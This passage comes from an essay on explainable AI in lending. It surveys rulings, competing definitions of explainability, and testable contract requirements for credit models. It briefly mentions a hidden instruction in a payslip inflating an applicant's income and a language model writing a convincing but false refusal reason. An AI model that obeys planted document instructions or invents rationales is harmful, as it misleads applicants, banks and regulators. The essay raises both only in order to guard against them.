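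That freedom is risky for the reasons Bordt and colleagues give. Congress wanted the notices partly because it thought lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions. A lender that can choose its explanation method after seeing the results could pick the one that makes its decisions look least discriminatory.

### Has a court or regulator accepted a rationale instead?

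None of these studies documents a regulator, auditor or court accepting a model's self-generated rationale where a rule required attribution or data provenance. The closest court examples of a mismatch are the rulings on aggregate weights, which involved a general explanation in place of an individual one.

Górski describes two other cases involving unexplained risk scores, but they differ in the reasons given for the decisions. In *Loomis* (2016), an American court accepted that COMPAS, the commercial system for predicting reoffending, could remain unexplained because it was a trade secret. The decision in the case had a separate rationale, which did not explain how the software worked. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials accepted, without any explanation, automated risk assessments that contributed to discrimination against families, and could say little more than that the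 computer had produced the result.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Refusal letters and audit files are mostly private, and an official who accepted a false rationale might never learn that it was false. Few lenders may so far have let a language model make or explain their credit decisions.

SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, observes in a white paper that courts and regulators have traditionally insisted that lenders explain why they refused credit, and that merely pointing to an algorithm conflicts with this practice. A letter written by a language model could appear to give such an explanation, so an official who receives one has to ask how the bank identified the reason.

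## Would shared definitions solve the problem?

Shared definitions would solve only part of the problem. If everyone agreed on what "explainable" means, a bank and its supplier could no longer sign a contract that each understands differently. But agreement would not make a weak explanation method accurate or stop a bank from choosing the explanation that is hardest to challenge.

### The case for one vocabulary

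Most people interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* thought common definitions were important. They may also matter financially. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that the Act's ambiguous wording creates a liability risk that would deter investment.

The broadest attempt at a common vocabulary is *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* by Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022). They invited 18 experts to a public online meeting in April 2021 and produced definitions for eight fields, including law, sociology, healthcare and machine learning. They illustrate the problem with the transparency of a car. Engineers will think of pistons and how the parts make up the engine, while legislators will think of how much the driver knows about starting, stopping and steering.

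Under Graziani and colleagues' shared definition, an AI system is interpretable if someone can translate its workings and results into language people understand "without affecting the validity of the system". The idea comes from mathematical logic, where a translation of one theory into another must keep every theorem valid. A refusal letter that names a factor the model never used ought to fail that standard, but it doesn't violate the definition's literal wording, because a false letter doesn't change the system. Graziani and colleagues also relax the definition to allow approximations, so Rudin's objection to approximations applies here too.

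Graziani and colleagues' taxonomy also keeps separate definitions of interpretability for some fields. In EU law, it means giving meaningful information about a system's logic and consequences, while in sociology it has to establish trust between people and machines. They say they don't want to impose one taxonomy, and theirs works better as a dictionary than as a standard. A bank could use it to look up what its lawyers mean, but the bank and its supplier could still cite different definitions.

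*The Tower of Babel in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Schneeberger, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) compares how ethics guidelines, laws and standards use these terms. The OECD, for example, has a single principle of "transparency and explainability" that covers both telling people they are dealing with AI, which a bank could do with one line on its website, and telling them which factors led to a result.

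Schneeberger and colleagues also describe two attempts to fix the AI Act's wording during negotiations. The Council wanted to replace "interpret" with "understand", which Schneeberger and colleagues consider equally vague. The European Parliament proposed a definition of transparency under which providers would use all generally acknowledged state-of-the-art means to make a system's output "interpretable". Schneeberger and colleagues welcomed this as a step towards precision, but it defined "transparency" using another disputed word, "interpretable". The final Act includes neither change.

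Schneeberger and colleagues want researchers to agree on a vocabulary to gain more influence over lawmakers and standards bodies. They propose that organisers collect the main definitions from influential papers and reviews. The researchers who wrote those papers and people attending XAI conferences would then rate each definition for precision, clarity and comprehensiveness. The organisers would share the results and repeat the vote until opinions converged, much as in the Delphi method, which builds consensus among experts through repeated questionnaires.

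The weakness of this plan is that the voters would be XAI researchers, who would probably choose definitions that suit their own research. Loan officers and applicants would have no say. Graziani and colleagues at least consulted specialists in law and labour rights.

### New definitions keep appearing

Two recent publications show how much new definitions can differ. One is the October 2025 paper by Teodorescu and colleagues, and the other is *Responsible AI in Business*, a guide published in February 2026 by TRAIBER.NRW, a German government-funded project for car suppliers.

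| Word | Teodorescu and colleagues | TRAIBER.NRW |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People without technical training can access and understand the system's internal mechanisms and decision processes | The company documents and discloses relevant information, such as the system's purpose, limits and data |
| Interpretability | Experts in the subject can understand the outputs, given the complexity of the model's design | People can understand the model from its structure, without a separate explanation method |
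| Explainability | The system can give reasons that at least experts in the subject understand | Methods make the model's behaviour or a particular decision understandable for a particular purpose |

If the bank published a thorough manual for a neural credit model, the model would be transparent under the German definition but not under the other one, because people without technical training still couldn't understand its internal mechanisms. If a language model refused the loan and wrote a convincing but false reason, it might count as explainable under the definition by Teodorescu and colleagues, which requires the reasons to be understandable but doesn't explicitly require them to be true.

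Teodorescu and colleagues also give a second set of definitions in the same paper. In this set, transparency covers every way an AI system conveys the meaning of its results to a user, including vague, purely qualitative ways. A bank that adopted the paper's definitions would therefore have to specify which set it was using.

Researchers who complain that a term has no agreed definition often add another. Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *Can Requirements Engineering Support Explainable Artificial Intelligence?*, complain that the field has no agreed definition of explainability, and then add their own pair of definitions. They define interpretability as looking at a model to see how its inputs relate to its outputs, and explainability as looking inside it. AI laboratories use "interpretability" for looking inside. Speith, in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence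 (XAI) Methods*, describes a similar trend in the classification of methods, where successive taxonomies have produced several competing approaches.

No one who proposes a definition has the authority to make everyone else use it. Even NIST and ISO, whose job includes standardizing terms, define explainability differently.

### The case for leaving the words open

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto by Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), describes one camp that tries to define the terms and another that considers this futile, impossible, counterproductive or unnecessary. It cites Krishnan, Lipton, and Ehsan and Riedl as examples of the second.

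Those authors are less opposed to definitions than this suggests. Krishnan comes closest to rejecting them, arguing in *Against Interpretability* that people should pursue their actual goals instead. Lipton divided interpretability into narrower ideas and defined several of them. In *Social Construction of XAI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2022) object only to a *single* definition at this stage of the field, and want researchers to state precisely what they mean by explainability whenever they write about it.

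Ehsan and Riedl compare XAI to the bicycle. Different groups wanted different bicycles, and some features, such as wheels of equal size, took a long time to become standard. Early bicycles had no brakes because the young men who rode them enjoyed the danger, and the penny-farthing had a huge front wheel. XAI is at an earlier stage. Researchers who work on language often explain an answer with more text, while those who work on images may highlight the pixels that mattered. Early XAI research focused on developers, and Ehsan and Riedl argue that fixing the definition then would have left little room for later work on people who aren't AI experts.

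This is a good argument about research, but it is less convincing for contracts and laws. Unlike a cyclist, who can check that a bicycle has brakes before buying it, a loan applicant can't check beforehand what the bank counts as an explanation, and needs a usable explanation now.

Longo and colleagues favor shared definitions. At a minimum, they want authors to say what they mean by each term, but they would prefer to define the terms "once and for all", after comparing existing uses and agreeing on criteria for a good definition. Elsewhere in the manifesto they propose a shared glossary with periodic updates, which seems more realistic.

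Legislators have a different reason for leaving words open. Schneeberger and colleagues explain that a law on AI has to cover many kinds of software, and that legislators can't amend it every time the technology changes. Legislators therefore write "technology-agnostic" rules about goals and often leave the technical details to standards. The GDPR, for example, was adopted in 2016, a year before Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations. Because it names no method, the Court of Justice could suggest in 2025 that a counterfactual might be enough. A detailed definition from 2016 might have ruled that out.

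A word with an open meaning can also suit different recipients. Information that is meaningful to an applicant may be useless to an auditor, so a rule that asks for "meaningful" information can require the bank to give each of them something different.

The disadvantage is that somebody has to work out what the words mean in each case. Courts do this one dispute at a time, and CK, a customer who was refused a €10 phone contract, waited more than five years. Standards can provide the detail sooner. But Schneeberger and colleagues point out that ISO and IEC keep the copyright and typically charge for access, that large companies can lobby the committees, and that the public has little control over private standards bodies.

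### Writing requirements without the disputed words

A requirement doesn't need the words "interpretability", "explainability" or "transparency" if it states who will receive the information, what they need it for, what kind of evidence they will get, and how someone will test it. Some laws already do part of this. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must tell people the main parameters used to decide who sees an advertisement and, where applicable, how to change them. This rule specifies the recipient and the content, but not a test. The American rule on refusal letters is similar.

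In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) recommend much the same discipline for research. They want researchers to define what they are explaining and to whom, and to make falsifiable claims. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its classification, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. They checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88%.

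They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it. The sample is small and may over-represent people who like these methods, but the results suggest that people will often not check whether a requirement is met if it comes without a test.

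Habiba and colleagues suggest a process for writing such requirements. A requirements engineer, whose job is to turn people's needs into specifications, would ask who needs an explanation, why they need it, how much is enough for each of them, and what to do if no explanation is possible. The process still includes agreeing on a common vocabulary, but only among the people working on one system, which is much easier than getting a whole field to agree. Habiba and colleagues have not tested the process.

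### "The system shall be explainable", rewritten

If the bank's contract with its supplier says that "the system shall be explainable", the bank and supplier could replace that sentence with the four requirements below. The numbers are illustrative, and the bank would need to run trials to choose realistic ones.

| Recipient | Purpose | Evidence | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | To contest the refusal or know what to change | The data the model used, and at least one change that would have led to approval | An outside tester makes the stated change in 200 refused applications and reruns the model, which approves all 200 |
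| Security team | To find out whether anyone replaced the model or altered its data | A tamper-evident log of every decision, with the time, model version, inputs and score | The team reruns 500 logged decisions and gets the recorded score every time, and finds all 20 alterations that testers secretly made |
| Loan officer overseeing the model | To decide when to override a score | The default rate for similar scores, the main factors behind this score, and a warning if the application is unusual | Testers put errors into 20 of 100 old applications. Officers with the evidence catch at least 15, and more than officers without it, while overriding at most 8 of the other 80 |
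| Regulator | To check how the bank treats different groups and where its data came from | Records of the sources of the training data, approval rates by group, and access to the model | The regulator recalculates the approval rates from the bank's raw records and traces 50 random training records to a named supplier |

The bank or its supplier could game any of these tests. In the applicant's case, the bank could truthfully report that a smaller debt would have reversed the refusal, without mentioning that a different postcode would have too. The contract could require the bank to try a fixed list of changes and report every one that reverses the decision. The supplier might then replace the postcode with an input that isn't on the list but gives much the same information, such as the applicant's nearest branch.

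The supplier could make the security test easier to pass by logging the inputs only after other software has processed them. If a hidden instruction in a payslip had already raised the applicant's income figure, the log would contain the false figure and the rerun would match. To detect this, the bank would also need a hash of each document, taken when it arrived.

In the loan officers' test, the supplier could choose to plant only the kinds of error that its warning software detects. An outside tester should therefore choose the errors and assign officers to the two groups at random. The test measures whether the evidence improves the officers' decisions, an approach that Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend over asking people whether they find an explanation plausible or satisfying.

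The regulator's test lets the bank choose a measure of fairness that makes it look good. For example, the bank might approve 60 of every 100 women and 60 of every 100 men. If 80 of those 100 women and 60 of those 100 men would have repaid, and the bank approved 56 of the 80 and 54 of the 60, it accepted only 70% of creditworthy women but 90% of creditworthy men. Teodorescu and colleagues list two measures of fairness that apply here, equal approval rates overall and equal approval rates among people who deserve approval. The bank would pass the first and fail the second, which is harder to apply because nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid. The regulator should choose the measures before seeing the results.

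The model's own account of its reasoning is not sufficient evidence that any of the four requirements has been met. The bank could have a language model write the letter to the applicant, but the letter would pass only if the change it described led to approval.

### What precise requirements cost

Precise requirements can become outdated. The applicant's test assumes that the model always gives the same score for the same application. If the bank switched to a language model whose answers vary between runs, one rerun would prove little, and the test would have to specify how many runs must end in approval. A bank and its supplier can amend a contract fairly quickly, but amending a statute would take years. A statute should therefore specify the recipient, the purpose and the kind of evidence, and a regulator or standards body should maintain the tests. The AI Act divides the work in a similar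 way, and the delays to its standards show the risk of leaving the tests to another body.

Some disputes about words would also remain. The loan officer's requirement mentions the "main factors" behind a score, and people can disagree about which factors those are, as they do over "principal reasons" in American refusal letters. But this question is narrower than what "explainable" means, and the contract could settle it by specifying how to calculate the main factors and which reference applicant to use for comparison.

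The tests also cost money. Rerunning a credit model a few hundred times is cheap, but having 20 loan officers each spend five minutes on each of 100 applications would take about 167 hours of their time. The bank might have to repeat the trial after every major change to the model, which would be harder for a small lender to afford. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that only four of the 34 people they surveyed had evaluated explanations with user studies, and cost may be one reason. They suggest using cheaper automated measures, once someone has shown that these predict how well people perform the real task.

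A bank that knows the tests in advance may also prepare only for them. Graziani and colleagues warn of "fair washing", in which someone presents an unfair model through a set of rules that look fair. Random samples and outside testers make this harder, but a bank could still pass all four tests and treat applicants badly in ways that no test covers.

The contract also covers only the purposes its writers thought of, and nobody would have thought to add a requirement about asthma for the model that predicted pneumonia deaths. The regulator's access to the model is the least precise item in the table, but it may be the most valuable because it lets someone investigate a fault that the writers didn't anticipate.
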